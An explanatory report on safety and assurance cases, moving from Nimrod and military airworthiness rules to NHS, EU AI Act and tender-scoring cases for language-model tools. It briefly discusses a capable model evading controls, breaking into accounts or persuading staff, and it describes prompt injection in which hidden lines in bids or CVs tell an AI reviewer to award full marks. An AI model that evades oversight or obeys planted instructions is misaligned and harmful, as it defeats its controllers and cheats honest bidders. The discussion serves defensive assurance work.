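Haddon-Cave asked for four principles to guide military airworthiness: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He made 84 recommendations, including an independent regulator and reforms to safety cases, the care of ageing aircraft, personnel, relations with industry, procurement and safety culture. He told the *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of them. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the first response, which included creating the MAA and changing how airworthiness was managed.

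Some of the MAA's current rules address the pressures that Haddon-Cave described. The ordinary chain of command may not direct or try to influence duty holders' safety decisions. If a duty holder objects that a budget decision would undermine safety, the planners must keep the objection on record for as long as it stands. Only a named person of at least two-star rank can overrule it, and even then nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the resulting risk.

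The quality of safety cases proved harder to change. In its manual, the MAA acknowledges that too many cases stored evidence without coherently linking it to the claim. The teams that bought and supported the equipment often still ran the cases, instead of the people who flew it. The MAA's audits also found a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust case, especially while the ministry was buying new equipment and bringing it into service. The MAA commissioned a study, which reported in 2016, and in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) it announced a new regulation meant to correct faults that the review had described nearly ten years earlier.

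### What became of "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming the "safety case" a "risk case", because he thought the old name invited writers to assume safety and then document it. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes his definition of a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels". He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown (written by the armed forces themselves), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". In his 2017 speech, he said the old system's faults included routine outsourcing, a lack of input from operators, bureaucratic length and "decorative 'shelf-ware'".

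The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues, and Defence Standard 00-056 still requires a safety case. Several ideas behind the proposal now apply to safety cases. The operating duty holder owns the case, its report should be clear and concise, and under the MAA's guidance a system "is unsafe until it is proven to be safe".

The term "risk case" has since reappeared in writing on AI. Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggested that reviewers of an AI safety case should also look at a risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but a second document could still help. If someone at QinetiQ had been required to argue in writing that the Nimrod was dangerous, the open hazards would have been the obvious place to start.

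### What the ministry requires for AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. Part 1, the directive, covers human-AI teams, the stages of development, safety, suppliers and assurance. It directs defence organisations to adapt their existing safety arrangements rather than duplicate them, so an aircraft with an AI component still needs a safety case and a duty holder.

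JSP 936 does not list permitted or forbidden systems, because the ministry judges compliance by how a system works, not what it does. The cover note says that some ideas may be impossible to carry out safely and ethically, but that it is "much more likely" that a project can succeed if it follows the directive. That is a reasonable attitude at the start of a project, but applying it to the finished system would repeat the assumption that undermined the Nimrod case.

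The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist when it was published. A team that cannot meet a requirement must understand the risk and plan how it will comply. A reviewer of a defence AI system therefore needs to ask which requirements the system does not yet meet and who accepted the risk in the meantime.

The ministry's first internal guidance included a template for describing a model, sets of assurance questions and a framework for managing ethical risk. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a project with the ministry's research laboratory, Part 2 of the directive is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk and is not available to the general public. Outsiders can therefore read the ministry's requirements for its teams, but not the full method for meeting them.

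The ministry published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a year later. By then each major defence organisation had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers oversee AI across a whole organisation, whereas a duty holder signs for the risk from a particular type of aircraft and can stop it flying. The difference matters most for office systems, such as software that ranks candidates for promotion. That software poses no obvious risk to life, so Defence Standard 00-056 would not apply to it and no duty holder would have to sign for it. JSP 936 is due for review at least every two years, so its first review is due by November 2026.

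The 2023 edition of Defence Standard 00-056 has some notes on machine learning in systems that endanger life. If engineers cannot trace a safety requirement to a particular part of a trained model, the contractor must supply an alternative argument that the system meets the requirement, so that the hazard log remains valid. The notes do not specify what kind of argument would be good enough. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, the contractor must also work out whether the behaviour is part of the design or is counter-evidence.

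### The American approach

The US Department of Defense also requires hazard analysis, but it does not base the decision mainly on a single written argument. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), engineers track each hazard and use its severity and probability to rate the risk as high, serious, medium or low. The rating determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but the armed service's most senior acquisition official must accept a high one. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

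Defence certification also relies heavily on testing. Under US law, major weapons programmes must undergo operational tests, in which military users try the equipment in realistic conditions. An official outside the armed services, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports the results to Congress before full production begins. For autonomous weapons, a 2023 directive also calls for rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational testing.

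The United States and Britain both require a person with authority to accept the risk. In the United States, that person usually belongs to the organisation that buys the equipment, and accepts hazards one at a time. The British operating duty holder, who is responsible for flying the aircraft, accepts all its risks together. Britain's Military Aviation Authority prefers a safety case because a simple risk assessment may not show how risks add up or affect one another. Realistic trials can expose faults that nobody thought to include in an argument, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare event such as fuel overflowing onto a hot duct.

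## What counts as the system, and who must argue for each part?

A duty holder in British military aviation takes formal responsibility for a whole aircraft and the people who fly and maintain it. A hospital that buys an AI model has no such predefined system, so the writers of its assurance case must first decide where to draw the boundary. They have to argue for everything inside it and can only make assumptions about the rest. If they draw it too narrowly, they leave out hazards and nobody looks for them. If they draw it too widely, the owner of the case has to make promises about people and companies outside their control.

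### Three boundaries for the clinic letters

In the invented hospital, the writers could define the system as the language model alone and use its error rate in test drafts as evidence. Suppose the software then fetches the wrong patient's notes and the model summarises them accurately. Under this assurance case, that would not count as a failure, even though a family doctor is about to receive a dangerous letter.

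A boundary around the product includes the software that fetches the notes, the screen where the doctor reads the draft, and the button that sends it. The writers would now find the wrong-patient hazard, but they still could not tell whether doctors have time to read the drafts or whether a clinic has started using the assistant for children.

A system boundary around the clinic adds the doctors, their training and workload, the hospital's rules and the managers who enforce them. Hazards at this level often come from ordinary practice. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe intensive care wards where nurses sometimes give a drug in an emergency before the doctor has written the prescription. An AI tool that required an electronic prescription first could delay the drug even when working as its makers intended.

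The hospital could also include the family doctors who receive the letters, or the company that trained the model. But it cannot make family doctors read a letter by Friday, so it could not support a claim that they all do. A workable rule is to include anything that can contribute to a hazard and that the hospital can change, and to write down the rest as assumptions that someone checks. The top claim is then about the clinic, with the cases for the product and the model beneath it.

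Bloomfield and Rushby, computer scientists who study assurance, observe that as systems contain more AI, people shift their attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They argue that the shift should go the other way. A hospital is more likely to succeed with safe use, because it can add a check outside the model without understanding how the model works internally.

Where to draw the system's boundary remains a judgement. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical AI company that uses its own model to write code. They drew the boundary around the company and kept harm to society outside it, because mixing the two would have made the analysis too diffuse to act on. They acknowledge that other analysts could plausibly have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. A reviewer should therefore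 ask for the reasons for a boundary as well as the hazards inside it.

### The BIG argument

The top claim is about the clinic, so the writers have to connect it to evidence about a model. Habli and colleagues at the University of York offer a template for this, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument.

A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own decisions, and involves those affected or their representatives. The hospital might catch more errors by having a second AI company check every draft, but that would expose patients' records to another firm. The case has to explain this trade-off and justify the choice.

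In an integrated case, a reader can trace a clinical danger down to a technical decision. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians made such changes in 3 per cent of cases, but the model recommended them in 35 per cent. The researchers added a penalty to the formula that the model minimises in training. The penalty was zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grew in proportion to any excess. They also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8 per cent of cases. Whether 8 per cent is acceptable cannot be determined from the formula, so that judgement belongs in the argument about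 the ward.

A grounded case relies on established safety practice. Its writers start from hazards, derive requirements from them and choose controls in proportion to the risk. A model's accuracy counts as safety evidence only if the writers can link it to a hazard.

The template joins arguments at three levels:

- Ethics: the benefits, the remaining risk and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected, and no group bears the risk without a benefit.
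- System: the AI system is safe enough throughout its working life, both within its intended operating conditions and outside them.
- Model: the model meets the safety requirements that the system argument assigns to it.

The argument for a single-purpose model follows six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. For each dangerous capability of a general-purpose model, the writers argue either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with it, or that controls reduce the risk.

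Joining the levels can expose a problem hidden by an average. Suppose that the three serious errors in the hospital's 1,000 test drafts all came from the 50 appointments held through an interpreter. If errors were spread at random, this would happen about once in 8,500 times. The model meets its overall target of fewer than 1 error in 100 drafts, but the rate for patients who need an interpreter is 6 in 100. The ethics argument therefore fails, and the hospital has to exclude those appointments or improve the notes from them.

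BIG is still mostly a plan for a case. Its examples come from separate projects, including a dressing robot and a satellite that detects wildfires, and each illustrates one part of the argument. Habli and colleagues say there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and they call for case studies of real AI systems. No completed BIG case is available yet, so nobody can check whether joining the levels improved a decision.

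### Accidents as failures of control

The system argument needs a list of hazards, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to produce it. Nancy Leveson, the American safety engineer who developed STPA, is also a well-known critic of safety cases. Older techniques mostly focus on parts that break, while STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Its handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), attributes some accidents to "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed".

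Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, in which each controller sends instructions down and receives feedback from below. A controller can be a person, a committee or a piece of software. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends including staff training, human oversight and government regulation.

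For each instruction, or control action, the analysts ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller fails to give it, if the controller gives it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action. Often the controller has a false picture of the process it controls. The signallers on the Cambrian lines had this problem when their screens kept showing speed limits that the trains no longer received.

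The control structure for the clinic letters has four levels:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | approves the policy, pays for doctors' time, starts or suspends the assistant | audits, incident reports, complaints |
| Clinical safety officer, who writes the policy | decides which clinics and letters the assistant may serve and how doctors must check drafts | counts of corrected errors, doctors' reports |
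| Doctor | requests a draft, then corrects, approves or rejects it | the draft and the patient's record |
| Assistant | writes the draft | the clinic notes |

One unsafe control action is the doctor approving a draft that contains the wrong dose. This could happen because the draft reads well and the screen does not show the dose the hospital prescribed. The case therefore needs a claim such as "Before approval, the screen shows the current prescribed dose beside each dose in the draft, and the doctor must resolve any difference." The hospital could test this claim by planting wrong doses in practice drafts. It would also need evidence that the prescribing record is up to date.

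Management may also suspend the assistant too late. Suppose the assistant drafts 2,000 letters a week, 3 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and doctors correct nine in ten of those errors. Doctors then make about five serious corrections a week, and a faulty letter goes out roughly every 12 days. If the error rate rises tenfold, they make about 54 serious corrections a week, and six faulty letters go out. If management reviews the assistant only every 13 weeks, up to 78 faulty letters could go out before it acts, even though the jump in corrections was obvious in the first week. The claim therefore has to include a time limit: "A named manager with the power to suspend the assistant sees the number of serious corrections every week, and suspends it within one working day if the number passes a set limit."

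STPA gives the hospital's case claims that someone can test. Without it, the case might have said only that doctors check the letters and management monitors the results. STPA does not show how likely each failure is, so the hospital still needs those figures to decide which to tackle first.

### What STPA found around a welfare decision tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to study how a Dutch city assesses welfare claims. The city's caseworkers use Avola, software that applies legal rules people have written into it. Avola learns nothing from data, so the study is evidence about control around a decision tool, not about trained models.

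In its public register entry on Avola, the city stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. Six of them annotated maps of the control structure. The combined map ran from the citizen and the caseworker up through the city's aldermen and council to the national parliament.

The analysis identified several ways a wrong decision could go uncorrected. If Avola worked from out-of-date personal data, a caseworker might trust the result because the software "implements the law". One participant suggested that caseworkers might also be short of time and might have to justify any disagreement with Avola in a report that quality staff would check, which would make it easier to agree.

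The city's own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights gave no error rate, stating of errors only that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city passes each complaint to the caseworker handling that case. Unless someone reviews the complaints together, nobody will notice a repeated error and ask the supplier to correct it. An ombudsman would have trouble too, because the assessment mentions "legal tests" of the software without describing them.

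These are possible routes to harm, and De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They did not speak to its developer, which may measure errors carefully, but they showed that the city's documents lack the feedback that its managers and watchdogs would need. A hospital could have the same gap if its doctors correct bad drafts and nobody counts the corrections.

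Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in what AI companies publish. They pieced together a description of a generic company from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and looked for a controller behind each action. For four kinds of action, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents, they found none. They found a controller who could expand a model's use inside the company, but none who could reduce it. Companies may have such controllers without disclosing them, but an outsider cannot rely on them in an assurance case until the company names them. Carlucci and colleagues also classed a "kill" command that arrives after the model has done damage as an unsafe control action.

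In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios in which they could arise. They drew the system boundary around the exchange between clinician and software, and deliberately left out poor data and faulty algorithms. Their analysis led to six design guidelines and a prototype that warns the clinician when two methods of explaining the software's diagnosis give conflicting results.

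The warning needs more work. In a test on 40 skin images, two methods of highlighting the important parts of an image overlapped by only 0.13 on average, where 1 is complete agreement. Hagiwara and colleagues treat anything up to 0.4 as low, so nearly every image would trigger the warning and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. They have not yet tested the prototype with clinicians.

### How England divides the work

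England's health service has two matching standards for the safety of clinical software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Under NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the manufacturer and the user organisation must each carry out their own risk assessment. The manufacturer must also keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

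The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018, before hospitals began using language models. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 of its focus groups in 2025 found important gaps, including in the governance of AI. The groups also thought the means of enforcing the standards were too weak. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards but are not strictly required to comply. Newer legal powers can make compliance mandatory, and since February 2026 they have extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers. The consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

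NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* shows how the two standards apply to AI. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts notes or letters from it, so it closely resembles the invented assistant. The hospital asks the supplier for its DCB0129 safety case report, then writes its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan under DCB0160. Staff must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it, and the hospital must collect its own performance data independently of the manufacturer. These requirements also apply to pilots.

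For the clinic letters, the work might divide like this:

| Claim | What the supplier argues | What the hospital argues |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rarely contain a serious error | test results for letters of this kind | results hold for its own clinics and notes |
| The doctor sees the right dose | the screen displays the prescribing record correctly | the prescribing record is current |
| Doctors catch most errors | the product makes differences easy to see | doctors have the time and training to check |
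| Someone stops the assistant in time | the product counts corrections and has an off switch | a named manager sees the count and acts on it |

Every row needs both parties. The conditions in a supplier's case become claims in the hospital's, much as application conditions do on a railway.

The scribe suppliers on NHS England's public registry certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their entries are complete and endorses none of the suppliers, which gives a hospital little basis for relying on the registry instead. If a patient is harmed, the hospital may also be liable, because it cannot pass its duty of care to a supplier.

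The hospital's part became more important in July 2026, when the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, suggest clinical codes or draft letters for a clinician to review. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment, or take clinical actions automatically, are still medical devices. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA tell hospital boards to watch for new functions that could change a product's status.

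The law requires manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The supplier of a letter-drafting tool that falls outside those rules may have no such duty. NHS England and the MHRA therefore want contracts to include rights to audit the supplier, monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the model.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

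The EU's AI Act makes a similar division in binding law. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants and judging claims for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

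The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and write instructions for use. It must also show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of the systems in Annex III.

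Under the Act, a deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose. A council that buys a general chatbot to draft emails and then uses it to judge benefit claims takes on the provider's duties, probably without the technical knowledge to meet them. The boundary in an assurance case therefore has legal force, because the system's stated purpose determines who is responsible for what.

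Few of these duties apply yet because an amending law, identified by Cooley as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The duties were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. The European Commission argued that companies need those standards to know what to do, and authorities need them to know what to check.

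The Act does not require anyone to write an assurance case. An assistant that only drafts letters would probably not be high-risk, so a hospital in the EU might have no legal duty to write even the underlying risk assessment. Where the duties apply, the provider's documents and the deployer's records would supply much of the evidence for a case, but somebody would still have to connect them in an argument.

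### What the model's supplier cannot or will not tell a deployer

Both the English standards and the Act's high-risk rules focus on two parties. A letter-drafting product often involves a third, the company that trained the general-purpose model inside it. Such companies have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They must tell firms that build products on the model about its capabilities and limits, but the Act does not require them to tell the hospital that uses the finished product.

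The model's developer could disclose some of what the hospital wants to know but often doesn't. This includes the exact contents of the training data, whether public test questions were among them, and who inside the company can withdraw a faulty model. NHS England also warns of a lack of control over how suppliers of externally hosted models process and handle data. A contract may secure some of this information, but a single hospital has little power to demand it from a large AI company.

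The developer does not know how often the model will make a serious error in this hospital's letters. Habli and colleagues point out that developers rarely specify an intended context for a general-purpose model, so developers' safety work concentrates on dangerous capabilities. They cite a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American government institutes for AI safety. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Those results may matter a great deal to society, but a doctor cannot use them to work out how often the model copies a dose wrongly.

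The hospital can fill this second gap with its own tests, as it did with the 1,000 drafts. It cannot discover the undisclosed facts by testing, so its case should list them as assumptions and explain why the clinic would still be safe if any one of them were false. For example, if the assistant might have a hidden weakness with rare drugs, the comparison with the prescribing record has to cover every drug.

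### When the AI reaches across the boundary

A control structure separates the AI from its controllers. Researchers on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the environment they reason about, question whether that separation can last. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* contrasts such agents with AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that is outside its environment. An assurance case usually treats an AI model much like AIXI, as something separate from its environment that takes in notes and produces a draft.

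That picture suits an assistant that can only write drafts. NHS England expects scribes to take on more advanced actions, such as ordering medicines and tests. Suppose the hospital lets the assistant write directly into patients' records. A few months later, it drafts letters from notes it partly wrote, and doctors check those drafts against the same notes. The record is then no longer the independent evidence it was when the hospital drew the boundary.

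Carlucci and colleagues describe this loop in a software company. The AI's code, tests and documentation build up in the company's codebase, and engineers come to judge the AI's later work by them. A mistake the AI makes consistently can then become part of the standard that should catch it, even if the AI doesn't intend this.

A highly capable model could create a harder problem by adapting its behaviour to avoid the checks. One method that Carlucci and colleagues used traces how ordinary variations in work combine into an accident. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best, and the researchers accept that this would not hold if a model were working against its controls. The writers of a case would then have to consider every account the model could break into and every person it could persuade, which they could not list in advance. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems*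 doubts that anyone can give strong safety assurances for a system not designed for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that it behaves as specified.

An institution can reply that it does not need to know everything a model could do if it can limit what the model can reach. The hospital could give the assistant read-only access to records, label all text written by AI, and have doctors check doses against a prescribing system that the assistant cannot edit. Engineers can test such limits without understanding the model. But the case then depends on the claim that the model cannot get round the limits, and that claim needs more evidence when the model is more capable.

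## What would a case look like for a government office that uses a language model?

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds an assurance case for a government office that scores suppliers' bids, where a language model replaces one of two human reviewers. The office has no record of the right scores, so it can't count serious errors the way clinicians in the invented hospital could, by comparing each draft letter with the patient's record. Most of the researchers work at Data61, part of Australia's science agency CSIRO.

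### The old process and the new one

In the old process, two people independently score each bid against criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores conflict, they discuss the bid or a third person moderates. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of the two people. The office gives the model the bid, the relevant policies and the scoring rules, and the model returns an assessment with reasons. The team did not train it on past evaluations, because it would then agree with the reviewers partly by imitating them.

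Lee and colleagues do not name the office, but Pollock's *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (2025) describes a very similar plan that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has worked on with Data61. The agency runs a panel of approved IT suppliers, and in one round it received 2,074 applications containing 14,444 case studies of the suppliers' earlier work (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024). Two people normally rate each case study from one to five, and the agency counts scores within one point of each other as agreement. The agency planned to introduce AI-assisted scoring in February 2026, according to its *AI transparency statement*.

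Nobody can look up the correct score for a bid. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from an overlapping team at Data61, gives four reasons why a correct answer may be missing. It may be unknowable, as with the work a losing bidder would have done. It may arrive years late, as when an approved supplier turns out to be fraudulent. It may cost too much to obtain, or an organisation may not collect it, perhaps to avoid measuring its own reviewers. Only an unknowable answer rules out a test altogether, so an office should say which reason applies before it settles for a comparison.

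### Kinds of claim and argument

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of an AI safety case into types. An assertion-based claim states that a system is safe, either in absolute terms or compared with something else. A constrained claim applies only under certain conditions, such as when bids are in English and contain only text. A capability-limited claim is based on something the system cannot do, such as send a contract to a supplier.

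They also distinguish six kinds of argument. The examples here are invented, apart from the comparative and risk-based ones:

| Argument | How it supports the claim | Example for a tender office |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | several safeguards together meet the criteria | one person reads every bid, and another reads every rejected bid |
| Comparative | the system does no worse than a reference | the AI and a person are no less consistent than two people |
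| Risk-based | the risk is below a set limit | inconsistency stays below 5% |
| Causal | engineers found the cause of a failure and removed it | the model misread price tables, so software now converts them to text |
| Capability-oriented | the system cannot do the harmful thing | the model has no access to the contracts system |
| Normative | the system follows an accepted standard | the process follows the government's procurement rules |

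The types of argument overlap, and a case can use several. The table is useful to a reviewer mainly because each type fails differently. A comparative argument fails if the reference is poor, and a capability-oriented argument fails if the model can bypass its limits.

### A marginal claim

For the tender office, Lee and colleagues chose a marginal claim, meaning a claim that the new arrangement is no worse than the one it replaces. They claim that, on the relevant measures, tender evaluation with the AI is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as it was with two people. They define marginal risk as a subtraction:

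marginal risk = risk with AI and human − risk with two humans

A negative result means the new process carries less risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. For this office, marginal risk may be all that anyone can measure soon.

But a marginal claim only compares a system with its baseline, and the baseline may be poor. If two human reviewers often choose weak suppliers, a new process can choose them just as often and still do no worse. Lee and colleagues found that published cases often make such comparisons without establishing to what extent the baseline itself had been assured. Their own case has the same gap. They omit the normative argument because procurement policy already accepts the two-person process, but that acceptance only means the office may use the process and doesn't show that it works well.

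The baseline can also move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this problem among AI developers, who are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Suppose the tender office allows each new model to be up to 5 percentage points less consistent than the last. Inconsistency could then rise from 3 per cent to 8 and then to 13, and every model would pass. To prevent this, the office would have to keep having two people score a sample of bids for as long as it relies on the claim.

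### Checking the figures

The evidence for the comparative argument comes from 200 synthetic tender cases, which the team prepared using the office's historical scoring rules. A pair of humans and a pair made up of the AI and a human scored the same cases independently. Inconsistency averaged 3.0 per cent for the two humans and 2.8 per cent for the AI and human, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points.

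Lee and colleagues also argue, in the threshold argument, that any extra inconsistency from the AI stays within a limit of 5 per cent. That limit applies to the difference in inconsistency between the two processes, which was −0.2 points, but they mistakenly compare it with 2.8 per cent, the level of inconsistency in one of them. A 5 per cent limit on the level would keep inconsistency below 5 per cent, whereas a 5-point limit on the difference would let it rise from 3 per cent to 8. They give no reason for choosing five in either sense.

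A sample of 200 also leaves room for chance. Assume that each percentage is a share of cases, and treat the two sets of results as independent samples of 200. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.028 × 0.972 / 200 + 0.030 × 0.970 / 200) ≈ 0.0168

or 1.68 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is −0.2 ± 1.96 × 1.68, which runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. So the AI could have halved the inconsistency or doubled it, and the test could easily have given the same result.

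On these assumptions, the process would pass a 5-point limit on the difference, because the whole interval is below 5 points. It would not clearly pass a 5 per cent limit on the level, because a standard interval for 2.8 per cent of 200 cases runs from about 1.3 to 6.1 per cent. Whether the process passes depends on which limit the office meant.

Neither assumption quite fits. Both pairs scored the same cases, so the data are matched, and the interval depends on how often one pair was inconsistent on a case and the other was not. The interval would hardly change if the two pairs were never inconsistent on the same case, but it would shrink to roughly −1.4 to +1.0 if both were inconsistent on the same five of the 200 cases. Lee and colleagues could calculate the interval from their data, but they do not publish how many cases both pairs were inconsistent on.

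The percentages may not be shares of cases, since 2.8 per cent of 200 is 5.6 cases. They might be average gaps between scores, or shares of many separate scores within each bid. Errors in scores from the same bid tend to occur together, so a thousand scores from 200 bids provide less information than a thousand independent scores. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping assistants, handles this by resampling whole cases, instead of single scores, 5,000 times. Lee and colleagues also used resampling, but they do not say which unit they resampled or how they defined inconsistency.

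The Digital Transformation Agency's own trial used 268 real past applications. Two humans agreed 81 per cent of the time and the AI agreed with a human 84 per cent of the time, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. If the two rates are treated as independent samples, the interval for the AI's advantage is about −3 to +9 points. The agency planned a test on 6,448 applications, which would narrow the margin to about 1.3 points either way. The trial also suggests that 3 per cent is not a typical rate of human disagreement. Either the synthetic cases were much easier to score than real applications, or the two teams measured different things.

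### Why agreement is not correctness

If bids are scored from one to five and scores within one point count as agreement, a program that gave every bid a three without reading it would agree with every human score of two, three or four. It might agree with each human more often than two careful people agree with each other, because people sometimes give the same bid a two and a four. The agency therefore also measured correlation, which shows whether the AI and the humans put bids in a similar order, but iTnews does not report the result.

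Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If the reviewers and the model all favour polished writing, they will agree on a well-written bid from a poor supplier. Chen and colleagues tried an AI reviewer on a similar task and found mild shifts in scores that may favour large suppliers. Lee and colleagues say they measured fairness and the quality of the written reasons, but they report a figure only for inconsistency, which concerns just one of the three properties in the claim "safe, fair, and reliable".

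An office also can't assume that its AI will agree with people as closely as an AI did in another test. Chen and colleagues found that the AI generally agreed with humans less than humans agreed with one another. Two recent papers found the same on other tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that two people who compared health advice reached 0.81 with each other, while four AI judges reached between 0.36 and 0.78 with them, though the judges mostly scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested a model on whether pictures matched sentences. The model scored 0.65 against the majority of three annotators but only 0.57 to 0.61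 against each one, while the annotators scored 0.64 to 0.68 against one another. The office's AI is supposed to replace one person, so comparing it with a panel's majority will give a flattering figure.

The office could gather some evidence of correctness itself. It could write test bids with known faults, such as a missing insurance certificate or a reference that contradicts the supplier's account, and count how many each pair catches. The 200 synthetic cases would have been a good place to do this. It could also have experts study a sample of real bids at length. The sample has to include bids on which the human and the AI agreed, so that it can expose mistakes they share. Chen and colleagues suggest saving such checks for high-risk cases where the two disagree, which would miss those mistakes.

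### Does the AI's score sway the reviewer?

The AI and the human scored each case independently in the test, but in use the system "assists" the human by producing assessments and reasons. If the reviewer reads these first, the two scores will tend to converge, even if the reviewer has stopped thinking. The office's main measure of safety is the inconsistency between these scores, so it would improve even as the human check got weaker.

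An institutional case needs the claim that the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the model's. System logs could support it by showing that the software hid the AI's score until the reviewer had submitted one. If the office wants reviewers to see the AI's assessment first, it needs a trial instead. The office could raise the AI's score by one point on a random half of practice bids, then compare the reviewers' average scores for the two groups. If the average is half a point higher for the bids with raised AI scores, half of the increase carried over into the reviewers' scores. Experiments on deference to AI in other kinds of work give good reason to run this trial before the system goes live.

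### Can a bidder plant instructions?

If a bid contains a line telling the reader to award full marks, a human reviewer will ignore it, but a language model may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The line may be invisible to a person reading the document. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a tool for detecting hidden instructions, reports finding them in numerous CVs, almost all telling the AI to recommend the candidate.

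The danger from hidden instructions varies with the model's task. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that very simple instructions could dominate an AI's review of a paper, although the AI reviews were mostly positive even without them. In an informal test for *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The tender office can't assume its own scoring instructions offer the same protection.

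The published case has no evidence on this point, since researchers prepared the 200 bids and had no contract to win. An average over honest bids is poor evidence about the few bidders who will look for a weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this vulnerability, but their method assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards, and an assurance case has to argue for that assumption.

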